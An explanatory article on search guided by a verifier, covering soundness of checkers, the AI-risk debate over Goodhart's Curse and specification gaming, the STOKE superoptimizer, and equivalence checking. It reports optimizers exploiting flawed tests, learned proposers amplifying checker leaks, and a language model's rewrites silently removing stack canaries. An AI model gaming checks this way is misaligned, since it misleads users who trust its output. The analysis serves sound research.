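# Search checked by a verifier: superoptimizers, AlphaDev and formal theorem proving

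## How search with a checker works, and why it matters to the debate on AI risk

In search with a checker, one program generates candidate answers and another mechanically accepts or rejects each one. The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. Superoptimizers such as STOKE use the method to look for the fastest or shortest instruction sequence that computes a given function. Google DeepMind used it in AlphaDev, which builds sorting routines, and in AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs that are then checked by Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

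These systems matter to the debate on AI risk because they are strong optimizers, and people disagree about what happens when a strong optimizer is given a slightly wrong objective. The fear is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that the people who wrote it did not want. A superoptimizer looks like a counterexample because it can try millions of programs, ranking them only by speed, and still return one that does the job of the original. Whether it is a counterexample depends on how the checking works.

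### The loop

In a small example, a processor holds a number x between 0 and 255, and the task is to find the fastest instructions that double it, with results wrapping round at 256 as they do on an eight-bit machine. The proposer, the part of the system that generates candidates, produces four: add x to itself, multiply x by itself, shift the bits of x one place to the left, and leave x unchanged. The checker tests each candidate against the specification, the formal condition that an accepted result must satisfy. Here, the output must equal 2x, wrapped round at 256, for all 256 possible inputs. Adding and shifting pass. Multiplying fails because 3 gives 9 instead of 6, and leaving x unchanged fails on every input except 0. An objective, such as running time, then ranks the candidates that passed. The search keeps the best one so far and repeats until it runs out of time or options.

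The proposer can use almost any method to generate candidates. It might list every instruction sequence in order of length, make random changes to an earlier candidate, or use a neural network that learns from the checker's past results. Many systems also give the proposer a partial score for candidates that nearly pass, because a yes or no alone gives the search very little guidance. However candidates are proposed and scored, the system returns one only after the checker accepts it.

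The objective ranks only candidates that have passed the checker, so the search rejects a wrong answer however fast it is. This makes a large difference, because the fastest of the four candidates does nothing. A search that combined correctness and speed into a single weighted score could well choose that candidate if the weights were slightly off.

### Sound and complete

Two properties describe how good a checker is. A checker is sound if it never accepts a result that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects a result that satisfies it. In symbols, let V(c) = 1 mean that the checker accepts candidate c, and let S be the set of candidates that satisfy the specification:

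- Sound: for every c, if V(c) = 1, then c is in S.
- Complete: for every c, if c is in S, then V(c) = 1.

Suppose a checker has two rules, that x + x equals 2x and that shifting x left by one bit equals 2x, and accepts a program only if it can turn the program into 2x with those rules. The checker is sound because it never accepts a wrong program. But it is not complete, because it rejects x + x + x − x, which is correct, since neither rule cancels the last two terms.

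Now suppose the checker runs each candidate on the inputs 0 and 2 and accepts it if both outputs are right. Every correct program passes, so this checker is complete. It is not sound, because a program that multiplies x by itself also passes (0 × 0 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 4).

Testing a program on all 256 inputs gives a checker that is both sound and complete, but this only works for small problems. A program with two 64-bit inputs has 2^128 possible input pairs, far too many for any computer to run. For programs in general, undecidability rules out a checker that always finishes and is both sound and complete. Designers who want a guarantee therefore usually give up completeness. A search with a sound but incomplete checker may miss the best program, or find nothing at all, but it will not return a wrong one.

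If the checker is sound, whatever the search returns satisfies the specification. The search returns only candidates with V(c) = 1, and by soundness every such candidate is in S. This holds for any proposer, because soundness covers every c, including candidates that nobody imagined and candidates that a hostile engineer designed to slip through. Making the proposer a thousand times faster or cleverer can change which member of S the search returns and how soon, but it cannot cause the checker to accept a candidate that violates the specification.

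That argument assumes that the proposer can influence the verdict only through the candidate it submits. If the proposer can overwrite the checker's memory, or if the checker runs on a processor that adds incorrectly, the checker is no longer the V in the argument. The trusted base is all the software, hardware and assumptions that must be right for an acceptance to be reliable.

### What a small leak does

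A nearly sound checker can accept a wrong program, and this becomes more likely as a search tries more candidates. Multiplying x by itself gives the same result as doubling it on exactly four of the 256 inputs: 0, 2, 128 and 130. A checker that tries one random input will therefore wrongly accept squaring as doubling one time in 64. With three independent random inputs, this falls to one time in 262,144, and with four, to about one in 17 million. Error rates this low are probably good enough for a program that a person wrote in good faith.

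Suppose each bad candidate independently has a probability p of one in a million of passing the checker, and the search tries n bad candidates. On average, n × p of them pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is very close to 1 − e^(−np).

| Bad candidates tried | Expected number accepted | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
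| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | about 99.995% |

Ten million candidates is not a large search for a computer. Cutting the leak a thousandfold, to one in a billion, would bring the last row back to about 1%, but searching a thousand times as many candidates would undo the improvement.

The rarity of good answers makes this worse. Suppose those ten million bad candidates come with a single correct one, which the checker accepts. The search then ends up with about eleven accepted candidates, ten of them wrong. On harder problems, where correct candidates are rarer, a smaller share of the accepted answers is correct, even though the checker is just as accurate. The search then ranks the accepted programs by speed. A program that skips part of its job is often faster than one that does all of it, so wrong candidates may well rank at the top, and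 the search picks a wrong program if even one of them is the fastest.

All of this assumes that the proposer is blind and finds leaks, the wrong answers that the checker accepts, at a fixed rate. A proposer that learns will find them more and more often, because training rewards whatever the checker accepts, whether it is a leak or a correct answer. If each leak it finds doubles its chance of proposing another of the same kind, twenty doublings raise the rate from one in a million to nearly one. Real training is less regular, but the rate moves in the same direction. A fixed set of tests is particularly easy to exploit in this way, because whatever passes it once will pass it every time. With a sound checker, the same training is harmless as far as the specification goes, because it can only reinforce satisfying the specification.

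### Where the guarantee can fail

A sound checker guarantees only that the results it accepts meet the specification, so there are three ways a checked search can still return a result its users would not want.

The arithmetic of leaks applies if the checker is unsound, either because it relies on a handful of tests, as in the example with 0 and 2, or because it was meant to be sound but has a mistake somewhere in its trusted base.

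A specification may differ from what its author wanted, and this difference is called the specification gap. For example, somebody who wants a sorting program might write that the output must be a list in ascending order, but forget to add that it must contain the same items as the input. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, so a sound checker will correctly accept it.

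A specification may also omit something that matters. A password checker can give the right answer on every input and still take slightly longer when the first letter of a guess is right, so an attacker who times the responses can work out the password one letter at a time. The specification was correct about outputs but did not cover running time. It can likewise omit power consumption, hardware faults, and what people do with the result. The line between a wrong specification and an incomplete one is not sharp, but a wrong condition only needs correcting, while fixing an omission requires describing more of the world, and no one knows in advance how much more.

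In the last two cases, more search can make the result worse even though the checker is flawless. The search still selects among accepted candidates for speed or length, so if the ones that exploit the gap are faster or shorter, a stronger search is more likely to find them.

### The dispute over strong optimization

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a system fulfils its goal literally but in a way nobody intended. He also doubted that building "tools", AI systems without goals of their own, would avoid the problem. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, observed in her notes, *Superintelligence 16*, that Bostrom seems to assume a powerful tool would be a search process. A participant took his argument to be that a strong enough search is more or less a goal, so tools end up resembling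 agents in the ways that cause problems. On that view, a superoptimizer is one of the systems to worry about, and we need to explain why it behaves well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, described a mechanism he calls Goodhart's Curse on a page of that name. It combines two older ideas. Goodhart's Law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The Optimizer's Curse is that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate. Suppose five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five others are worth minus $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. Even if all the estimates are unbiased, picking the highest one selects a bad action about nine times in ten, because the least accurate estimates are the most likely to be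 highest. The average error in the winning estimate grows with the number of options.

Yudkowsky concludes that optimizing hard for a measure U, which its designers hoped would track their true values V, tends to find places where U is higher than V. This happens without malice, because very large values of U are unusually easy to find there. A flaw that was only conceivable when somebody wrote the objective becomes one to expect, and a more powerful optimizer will magnify smaller flaws because it searches more of the space.

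His treatment includes a third term, T, that fits checked search closely. T is the formal target, which sits between U and V, and U is the system's current estimate of it. As the system learns more, U gets closer to T, which removes one class of error but leaves the distance between T and V. In his example, designers define human values as some function of the human brain. The AI at first has little information about brains, so it treats human objections as evidence and stays cautious. Later it scans a brain in full, is no longer uncertain, and calculates that feeding people heroin maximizes T as defined. In a checked search, the checker's verdict corresponds to U, the specification to T and the intention to V. A sound checker removes every case in which U is higher than T, but it does not change the gap between T and V.

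*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) says more bluntly that any inexact measure must diverge from the goal at the extremes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) extends the case to general-purpose AI and usefully separates two problems. The first is getting a model to satisfy the objective its developers specified. The paper calls the belief that training achieves this the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", and argues that it fails in every realistic setting because of errors of approximation, estimation and optimization. The second, older problem is specifying the right objective. A checked search avoids the first problem. Its network may satisfy its training objective as badly as any other, but the search returns only answers that satisfy the specification, because the checker rejects the rest.

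None of this proves that every small flaw ends in disaster, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has yet written out convincingly the exact conditions under which the curse applies. In one of his examples, the thing wanted, X, and the thing measured, Y, have a joint normal distribution. If their correlation is 0.8, an option that scores five standard deviations above average on Y will on average be four above average on X. That is less than the Y score suggests but still an excellent result, and choosing the highest Y was the best policy available. Divergence at the extremes can therefore mean a slight disappointment or a catastrophe, depending on the shape of the error.

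*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) treats how close an AI's goals must be to human goals as a quantitative question. People have different values without regarding each other's as catastrophic, so some range around a person's values must be good enough, though nobody knows how wide it is. As evidence that machines can land close to a target, Grace cites artificial faces. Children drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, so that the result is no longer a face, but systems that learn from many examples almost never make mistakes like that. She also points to corporations, which pursue goals, exceed any individual's abilities and do not share human values exactly, yet which society has more or less kept under control. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

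Grace's examples include no superoptimizers or theorem provers, and her argument does not easily apply to them. Her faces come from a generator that produces typical faces, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a search for whichever image scores highest on some measure of being a face. People also usually write specifications by hand. The sorting specification that omitted the requirement to return the same items contains the same kind of error as a face generated without a nose, which Grace expects learning from examples to avoid. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, are unpersuaded for broader reasons. They contend that existing work already answers her points, or that the points no longer apply once one states the argument for risk slightly differently.

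Other writers discuss software closer to checked search. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools using the example of Google Maps, in a passage that Grace included in *Superintelligence 16*. The software scores many routes and displays the best one, which the user is free to ignore. A tool reports the highest-scoring action, whereas an agent carries it out, and Karnofsky held that programmers can nearly always separate finding the action from carrying it out. Grace added that a search for the plan that would produce the most paperclips does not favor plans that sound attractive, whereas a search for the words that would get the user to produce the most paperclips favors persuasive wording. Another participant mentioned general-purpose constraint solvers, which search very large spaces for values that meet a list of formal conditions.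 He could pause one mid-search, examine its state and predict its next steps exactly, and he was confident that no agent would emerge inside it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler reverses the pessimists' premise. He argues that strong optimization is itself a strong constraint, and that optimizing a system for a bounded task is a bounded task. The doubling program illustrates how this could be true. The more strongly a search favors programs with fewer instructions, the less room a program has to do anything but double. Optimization then removes unintended extras, provided that a checker rejects any program that doesn't double correctly.

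Much of the disagreement is about that proviso. One of Yudkowsky's objections in his reply to Karnofsky, as Grace summarized it, was that a non-catastrophic tool does not seem easy to specify formally. He might say the same about superoptimizers. They have an unusual advantage because the original program serves as the specification, and hardly anything else that people want already exists in a working version. A system that only proved theorems chosen in advance might be about as safe as a powerful system can be, but a critic could grant that and still ask how many important problems have already been stated as theorems.

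It is also unclear how much the good record of these systems counts against the pessimists. Goodhart's Curse predicts trouble where the measure is higher than the true value. In the doubling example the two are equal, so the theory predicts no trouble, and finding none does not refute it. A harder test would combine a strong search and a sound checker with a slightly wrong specification. If the results were usually fine, that would begin to answer Grace's question of quantity. If the search exploited the flaw every time, the credit for the superoptimizers' record would belong to the people who wrote their specifications.

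## Superoptimizers: how STOKE searches for faster programs

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and then speeds them up with rules its engineers wrote. A superoptimizer searches through instruction sequences directly, so it can find programs that those rules would not produce. The program it starts from serves as the specification, which defines what the new program must compute.

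### Massalin's exhaustive search

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described a program that searched for the shortest equivalent of a given piece of Motorola 68020 machine code. It generated every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, and stopped at the first match.

One of its results was a new way to compute signum, the function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Most programmers would use comparisons and jumps. A compiler of the time needed nine instructions, and a clever programmer could manage with six. The search found four, none of them a jump:

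1. Add x to itself. This pushes the sign bit into the carry flag, a one-bit store for overflow, so the flag is 1 if x was negative.
2. Subtract a second register from itself, and subtract the carry too. Whatever the register held before, it now holds −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the first register. The carry is now 1 unless x was 0.
4. Double the second register and add the carry. This gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 for zero, and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x.

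Massalin at first compared programs exactly, by writing each output as a logical formula of the input bits. This method checked about 40 programs a second, enough to search programs of up to three instructions. Running each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs raised the rate to 50,000 a second, because most wrong programs fail on the first or second input. For the signum function, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. These are only about 2,000 of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs, so a wrong program could pass. The exact formulas for most interesting programs were too large to fit in memory, so Massalin stopped using them, checked the surviving programs by hand and found no wrong ones.

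Enumeration is practical only for short sequences because each extra instruction multiplies the number of sequences to test. With 100 choices for each instruction, there are 100 million sequences of length four, which take about half an hour to test at 50,000 a second. Length five takes over two days, and length six takes more than seven months. Massalin reached 12 instructions in several hours by allowing only 10 to 15 kinds of operation and skipping any sequence that contained an obviously wasteful step, such as copying X to Y and then Y back to X. Modern processors have hundreds of operations. With 400 choices per instruction, there are about 4 × 10^28 sequences of length 11, even before counting the choice of registers.

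Later systems avoided some of this work. Denali, from 2002, considered only programs it could derive from the original using expert-written rules known to preserve meaning, so it missed any program those rules could not produce. Bansal and Aiken's 2006 system stored replacements for short instruction sequences in a database and applied them repeatedly along a longer program. It replaced sequences of up to six instructions with sequences of up to three.

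### Random edits and a cost function

In *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken gave up the guarantee of finding the best program so that they could handle longer ones. Their system, STOKE, edits a program at random and uses a score to decide whether to keep each edit. It works on machine code for x86-64 processors, the kind in most PCs, and only on stretches of code without loops.

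The user supplies a target T, the compiled program to improve. A candidate R has 50 slots, each holding one instruction or nothing. At each step STOKE makes one of four edits:

- It changes the operation in one instruction, for example from add to subtract (probability about 0.16).
- It changes one operand, the register or constant that an instruction works on (0.5).
- It swaps two instructions (0.16).
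- It replaces a whole instruction with a random one, or with an empty slot (0.16).

A cost function then scores the result, with lower costs being better:

c(R) = eq(R) + perf(R)

The correctness term, eq, is zero only if R gives the same outputs as T from every starting state. The outputs are the registers and memory that the surrounding program uses later, so it does not matter what R leaves elsewhere.

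Proving equivalence at every step would be far too slow, so during most of the search STOKE estimates eq by running R on test inputs, 32 by default. It counts the bits that differ between each output and the target's, so a program with three wrong bits scores better than one with thirty. It also adds penalties for errors such as reading a register whose value is undefined.

Schkufza and colleagues found that this count was too strict. A candidate that computed the right value but left it in the wrong register could get the worst possible score. They changed the rule to look for the closest match in any register of the same size and add a small penalty if that register was the wrong one. On their main benchmark, the search found a program that passed every test under the new rule, while under the strict rule it did barely better than random guessing in the same time.

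The performance term, perf, is the sum of the typical delays of the instructions in R, relative to the same sum for T. This ignores the processor's ability to run several instructions at once, so at the end STOKE takes the candidates whose cost is within 20% of the lowest, times them on real hardware and returns the fastest.

### One acceptance decision

If STOKE kept only improvements, it would soon reach a program that no single edit could improve, even though much better programs existed elsewhere. It therefore sometimes accepts an edit that makes things worse. The rule comes from the Metropolis algorithm, a method for sampling from a very large set so that likelier items turn up more often. STOKE gives each program a probability proportional to e^(−βc), where β is a constant set to 0.1, so cheap programs are likelier than expensive ones. The chance of accepting a change from R to a new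 candidate R* is

α = min(1, e^(−β(c(R*) − c(R))))

This is the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 1. Taking a ratio avoids having to add up e^(−βc) over every possible program. The formula is this simple because each edit is exactly as likely as the edit that undoes it. (The 2012 text prints a ratio of costs in one equation where the difference belongs, but its later derivation has the difference.)

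Suppose the target program doubles an eight-bit number x. The current candidate copies x to the output, and the proposed edit would make it output the square of x instead. The test inputs are 3 and 5.

| Input | Correct output | Copy: output and wrong bits | Square: output and wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 (00000110) | 3 (00000011), 2 wrong | 9 (00001001), 4 wrong |
| 5 | 10 (00001010) | 5 (00000101), 4 wrong | 25 (00011001), 3 wrong |

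Copying has six wrong bits and squaring has seven. If a copy takes one processor cycle and a multiplication takes three, the costs are 7 and 10. The target's own delay is the same in both cases, so it cancels. Changing the copy to a squaring raises the cost by 3, so α = e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. STOKE draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the edit if the number is below 0.74. An edit that raised the cost by 30 would have a 5% chance of being accepted. Adding x to itself has no wrong bits and costs 1, so STOKE would always accept it.

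Drawing the random number before running the tests saves time. If the draw is 0.5, the highest acceptable cost is 7 + ln(2)/0.1, or about 13.9, and STOKE can stop testing a candidate as soon as its running total passes that limit. Schkufza and colleagues report that this almost tripled the number of edits they could try per second.

### Why the search has two phases

An early version of STOKE could turn unoptimized code into something like the output of a good compiler, but it rarely matched code written by an expert. The expert versions often used a different algorithm. To reach one by small edits, the search would have to build the new algorithm alongside the old one, while the value of the cost function rose, and delete the old one only at the end. The Metropolis rule permits this, but it would almost never happen.

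Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. In the synthesis phase, STOKE starts from random instructions, ignores speed and looks for any correct program. In the optimization phase, it starts from programs known to be correct, including the original, and uses both terms of the cost function. The search can still pass through incorrect programs on the way to faster ones. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

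Synthesis works when the search can find a program in pieces, each of which gets some of the output bits right. It failed on three of the paper's benchmarks, including one that rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by just one bit on each test. That program scores almost perfectly but doesn't help the search find the right answer. STOKE still found good versions of all three benchmarks by starting from the original programs.

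### Tests guide the search, and a formal check decides

On these benchmarks, STOKE could run just under 500,000 tests a second but fewer than 100 formal equivalence checks. It therefore runs the formal check only on candidates that pass every test. The check uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true, to look for a starting state from which the two programs give different outputs. If the solver proves that none exists, the programs are equivalent.

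If the verifier finds a starting state for which the candidate and the original program give different results, the candidate is wrong, and that state becomes a new test. The new test matters because a failed formal check adds only one point to the cost function, the same as a single wrong bit. The test then catches the mistake whenever it recurs in the search. Schkufza and colleagues found that a few failed checks were usually enough to produce a set of tests that predicted correctness well.

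The README for the released code, *STOKE*, includes an example in which the target program counts the 1s in a 64-bit number. One x86 instruction does this, and a similar one counts only the 1s in the lower 32 bits. If every test input fits in 32 bits, both instructions give the same results and the search may return the wrong one. They differ on 2^32, whose only 1 is just above the lower half, so the 64-bit instruction gives 1 and the 32-bit instruction gives 0. Once a formal check finds such an input, adding it to the tests rules out the 32-bit instruction.

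The same README shows a progress report from partway through a search. The lowest-cost program found so far has a cost of 9 but is wrong, and the lowest-cost program that passes the tests has a cost of 15. A system that returned the lowest-cost program at that point would return a wrong one. The search therefore does exploit STOKE's cost function, as the program that always returns zero also shows. STOKE's results are correct because it discards wrong programs before returning anything.

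How reliably STOKE discards incorrect programs depends on its settings. In the README's main example, the search uses eight tests and then checks the result on 1,016 others, but it doesn't prove the result correct, because the formal check is optional. For code with loops, the standard formal check follows each path only to a fixed depth, which is two by default.

### What STOKE found

Schkufza and colleagues started from unoptimized code produced by the LLVM compiler. They compared STOKE's results with the output of two production compilers, gcc and Intel's icc, at full optimization (-O3 for gcc). Most of the benchmarks were 25 short programs from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of bit-manipulation tricks. The others included a linear algebra routine, a loop over a linked list, and a piece of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

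The OpenSSL code performs a step of Montgomery multiplication, a method for arithmetic on very large numbers. It multiplies two 64-bit numbers to get a 128-bit result and then adds two more numbers. The code from gcc splits the large multiplication into four smaller ones and combines the results. STOKE found that a single x86 instruction could do the whole multiplication, once other instructions had moved the inputs to the right places. Its version had 11 instructions, 16 lines fewer than gcc's, ran 1.6 times as fast, and was slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand for OpenSSL. The formal check confirmed that it was equivalent to the original. The paper also says that, as far as its authors know, the code is optimal, but no checker established this, and a random search cannot prove that no better version exists.

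On the other benchmarks, STOKE usually matched the compilers and sometimes beat them. One program from *Hacker's Delight* cycles through three values using bit operations that avoid slow jumps. Modern x86 processors have an instruction that moves a value only if a condition holds, which makes those bit operations unnecessary. Both compilers translated the bit operations literally, while STOKE found a simpler program that uses the conditional instruction.

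For the linear algebra routine, STOKE found a version that processes four numbers at once, but the code printed in the paper looks wrong. The routine works on 32-bit integers, but the printed instructions multiply and add in separate 16-bit pieces, so adding 1 to 65,535 would give 0. Random tests would catch this error almost immediately, so it may well be a misprint.

STOKE did worse on the linked list, where its code was slower than gcc's. It could edit only the code inside the loop, so it could not move a memory access out of the loop as gcc did.

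These results show that random search can beat a mature compiler on short, self-contained calculations. They are weaker evidence about ordinary software, which is full of loops. STOKE's README, written after several years of further work, calls it a research prototype and says its developers could not yet expect it to improve on a compiler for a generic loop. Nobody was actively developing it by then.

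### A student replication

*Evaluating STOKE* (Kowalewski, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, repeated four of the experiments on a laptop, using configuration files from the STOKE repository. STOKE's version of the program that cycles through three values took 1.23 seconds, compared with 2.52 seconds for gcc's. STOKE cut a bit-counting program from 49 instructions to one, but the program ran only 10% to 14% faster. The linear algebra routine and the linked list barely changed. Every speed-up was smaller than in the original paper.

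The largest of them is doubtful. Given an input x, the cycling program should return a if x equals c, b if x equals a, and c otherwise. STOKE's four-instruction version, as printed in the thesis, always returns c. If the listing is complete, the program is fast because it leaves out both comparisons. Random tests would almost certainly miss this, because two random 32-bit numbers are equal only about once in 4.3 billion tries. A sound equivalence checker would reject the program.

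Kowalewski also tried new programs, with poor results. STOKE's version of a function with many unreachable branches ran at least 13% slower than gcc's, which had reduced the function to returning zero. STOKE found nothing usable for two programs with loops after about 24 hours of searching. Its version of a function that adds up the length of a traveling salesman's route passed every test that STOKE generated, but crashed when Kowalewski put it into the full program. He concluded that passing the tests does not guarantee safety.

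The thesis is better evidence about how hard STOKE is to use than about how fast its programs are. Kowalewski notes that a more experienced user might have found better settings, and he tried only three random seeds. For two of the new programs, his table contradicts his text about whether STOKE's version was faster or slower. Some of the code labeled as fully optimized gcc output copies every value to memory and back, which is typical of a compiler with optimizations turned off.

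### Later superoptimizers

*Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2015), which shares some authors with STOKE, relaxes the specification because the fastest code is often correct only for some inputs, for example when two arrays do not overlap in memory. The system finds a useful condition and then proves that the new program matches the original whenever the condition holds, even if the code has loops. The resulting programs were often several times as fast as a production compiler's, but somebody has to make sure that the rest of the software never breaks the condition.

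*Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) trained a model to choose STOKE's edits instead of using fixed probabilities. *EquiBench* (2025) used STOKE to generate pairs of programs for testing whether language models can recognize equivalent code, and labeled a pair equivalent only if formal verification succeeded. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) cites the solver check on each candidate as one reason that superoptimizers require so much computation. Its compiler consults a solver about the existing code instead of searching for new programs.

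Language models can replace random edits altogether. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rewrite the assembly code that gcc produces at full optimization. The 8,072 programs in the dataset averaged 130 lines and included loops, which existing equivalence checkers could not handle, so the team relied on tests. During training, a rewrite received no reward if it failed any test, and a reward equal to its speed-up if it passed them all. On 200 programs held back for evaluation, training raised the share of rewrites that passed every test from 61.4% to 95.0% and the average speed-up from 1.10 to 1.46 times. Whenever a rewrite failed or was slower, the team kept gcc's version and counted the speed-up as 1.

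The tests ran 96.2% of the lines in the evaluation programs, but they did not check those lines on every possible input. Wei and colleagues also sorted the changes made by Claude Opus 4, the best of the untrained models, into nine types. One type was the removal of stack canaries, values that a compiler places in memory so that the program can detect an overflow before an attacker exploits it. Without them, the program gives the same output on ordinary inputs and does slightly less work. A user who wanted only speed might accept losing this protection, but tests that compare outputs would not reveal the loss to a user who wanted to keep it.

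*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) surveys several other systems that pair a language model with a formal tool. LLM-Vectorizer, which rewrites loops to process several values at once, uses Alive2, an equivalence checker for LLVM code that follows loops only up to a limit. Alive2 accepts 38.2% of its test programs. T-LLM combines a formal tool with a language model acting as a judge. Because the judge can be wrong, T-LLM loses the formal tool's guarantee, and its reported false-acceptance rate is 33.8%.

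Ye and colleagues instead have the language model write the proof. Their agent receives a function in Lean and must produce a faster one, along with a proof that the two are equal on every input. Lean's proof kernel, the small core that checks finished proofs, accepts or rejects it. STOKE's solver had to find each proof itself, which limited the programs it could handle. Lean's kernel only has to check the agent's proof, so the agent can replace an entire algorithm if it can prove that the replacement is equivalent. In one case, the original function found the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list by trying every combination. The agent's version stored intermediate results in a table, and its proof related the table entries to the original calculation.

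The agents found faster, proved versions of 156 out of 189 short functions. The median speed-up was only 1.117 times, but a few very large gains raised the geometric mean to 1.851. The team then translated 17 real applications into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust, and the agents produced 92 proved replacements. Of 51 test scenarios, 47 ran faster, and the average gain across all scenarios was about 12%.

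The proofs also cover programs that are fast only on certain inputs. The agent can prove that a specialized function is correct whenever a condition holds, then add a test that falls back to the original function when it does not. The combined program must run the test each time, but it is correct on every input, so its correctness does not depend on the rest of the software ensuring that the condition holds.

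For the 17 applications, however, each proof compares the new function with the Lean translation, not with the original code. Ye and colleagues checked the translations by running both versions on many inputs and comparing the results. If a translation is wrong on an input they did not try, a faster version can contain the same mistake and still have a valid proof.

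## Equivalence checkers: what they prove about two programs

An equivalence checker tries to prove that two programs give the same outputs on all inputs. For programs without loops, the usual method is to combine both programs into one logical formula and give it to an SMT solver.

### Two programs, one formula

Consider two programs that should return 1 if a 32-bit number x is negative and 0 otherwise. Program A returns the top bit of x, which is 1 for negative numbers. Program B negates x and returns 1 if the result is greater than zero. The checker names each intermediate value and writes each step as a statement about strings of bits:

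- a = the top bit of x
- y = 0 − x, wrapped round to 32 bits
- b = 1 if y > 0, and 0 otherwise
- a ≠ b

The line for a describes program A, the lines for y and b describe program B, and the last line is true only if their outputs differ. A program with branches would need more if-then-else expressions like the one for b. If the programs have no loops, the list has a fixed length.

The solver looks for a value of x that makes every line true. It can reason about the bits instead of trying the numbers one at a time. Negating a number means flipping all its bits and adding 1. Suppose the top bit of x is 1, so that a = 1. The outputs differ only if b = 0, which means that y is zero or negative. Since x isn't zero, y isn't either, so the top bit of y must be 1. Flipping turned that bit into 0, so adding 1 must have carried all the way up to it. That happens only if the other 31 bits were all 1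 after flipping, and therefore all 0 in x. The only such number is a 1 followed by 31 zeros, or −2,147,483,648. If the top bit of x is 0, the same reasoning about carries shows that the outputs are the same.

The programs return different results on this one input because the largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. Negating −2,147,483,648 therefore wraps around to the same negative number, and program B returns 0.

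A million random tests would have about a one in 4,300 chance of finding the difference, and it would take about three billion tests to have an even chance. Massalin's 2,000 or so inputs for the signum function would also miss it. A careful tester would probably try the most negative number, but in another pair of programs the bad input could be any number. With 64-bit numbers, the chance for a million random tests falls to about one in 18 trillion, while the argument about carries stays the same.

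With a fifth line added, x ≠ −2,147,483,648, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no value of x makes all five lines true. Any other input on which the programs differed would have been a solution, so this proves that they agree on every input except −2,147,483,648.

The solver can also run out of time. A formula over fixed-length bit strings has finitely many possible inputs, so there is always an answer, but finding it may take too long. A search that rejects a candidate whenever the solver times out may miss good programs, but it does not accept incorrect ones.

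### What "equivalent" leaves open

Whoever writes the line a ≠ b has to decide which differences count, including which registers and memory hold outputs. *Equivalence Checking as the Backbone of Compiler Development* (Bansal, 2022) gives an example with two x86 registers, eax and ecx. The original code subtracts eax from ecx, copies the result to eax and subtracts 1. The replacement flips the bits of eax and adds ecx. If eax starts at 3 and ecx at 10, both versions leave 6 in eax, but the original leaves 7 in ecx and the replacement leaves 10. They are equivalent only if the rest of the program never uses the value left in ecx.

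Another decision concerns undefined behavior, where a language places no requirement on what the program does. Negating the most negative integer is undefined in C, so a C compiler may replace program B with program A, even though their machine-code versions differ. It may not replace A with B, because that would add an undefined case where the original had a definite answer. Compilers routinely make such one-way changes, which is why Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, check for refinement instead of equivalence. If S(x) is the set of results that the original program may give on input x, and T(x) is the same set for the new program, refinement requires T(x) to be a subset of S(x) for every x.

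Pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, raise a similar problem. Suppose a program twice adds the number at address p to the number at address q. Adding double the number at p in one step is equivalent if p and q are different addresses. If they are the same address and it holds 5, the original program produces 20 and the replacement produces 15. The checker must either reject the replacement or accept it on the condition that the addresses differ, as in the conditional proofs of Sharma and colleagues.

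### Equal outputs can still leak a secret

The formula also normally leaves out running time, which can be dangerous in cryptography. Many cryptographic programs raise a number g to a power k, where k is the secret key, by going through the bits of k. For each bit, the program squares the result so far, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by g. The binary keys 1111 and 1000 both take four squarings, but 1111 takes four multiplications and 1000 takes only one. An attacker who times the whole calculation can estimate how many 1s the key contains, and one who can time each step can read the key.

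A common defense is to multiply every time and discard the product when the bit is 0. The safe and leaky versions give the same output for every g and k, so a sound equivalence checker would accept either as a replacement for the other. A search for faster code would tend to replace the safe version with the leaky one, because the discarded multiplications take time and never affect the output.

Ordinary compilers can cause the same problem. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023) warn in *CryptOpt* that aggressive optimization may remove protections against side channels, which are unintended sources of information such as running time. They cite a paper by Kaufmann and colleagues describing an attack on the encryption program Curve25519-donna. Microsoft's 2015 compiler had turned its constant-time source code into a program that did not run in constant time.

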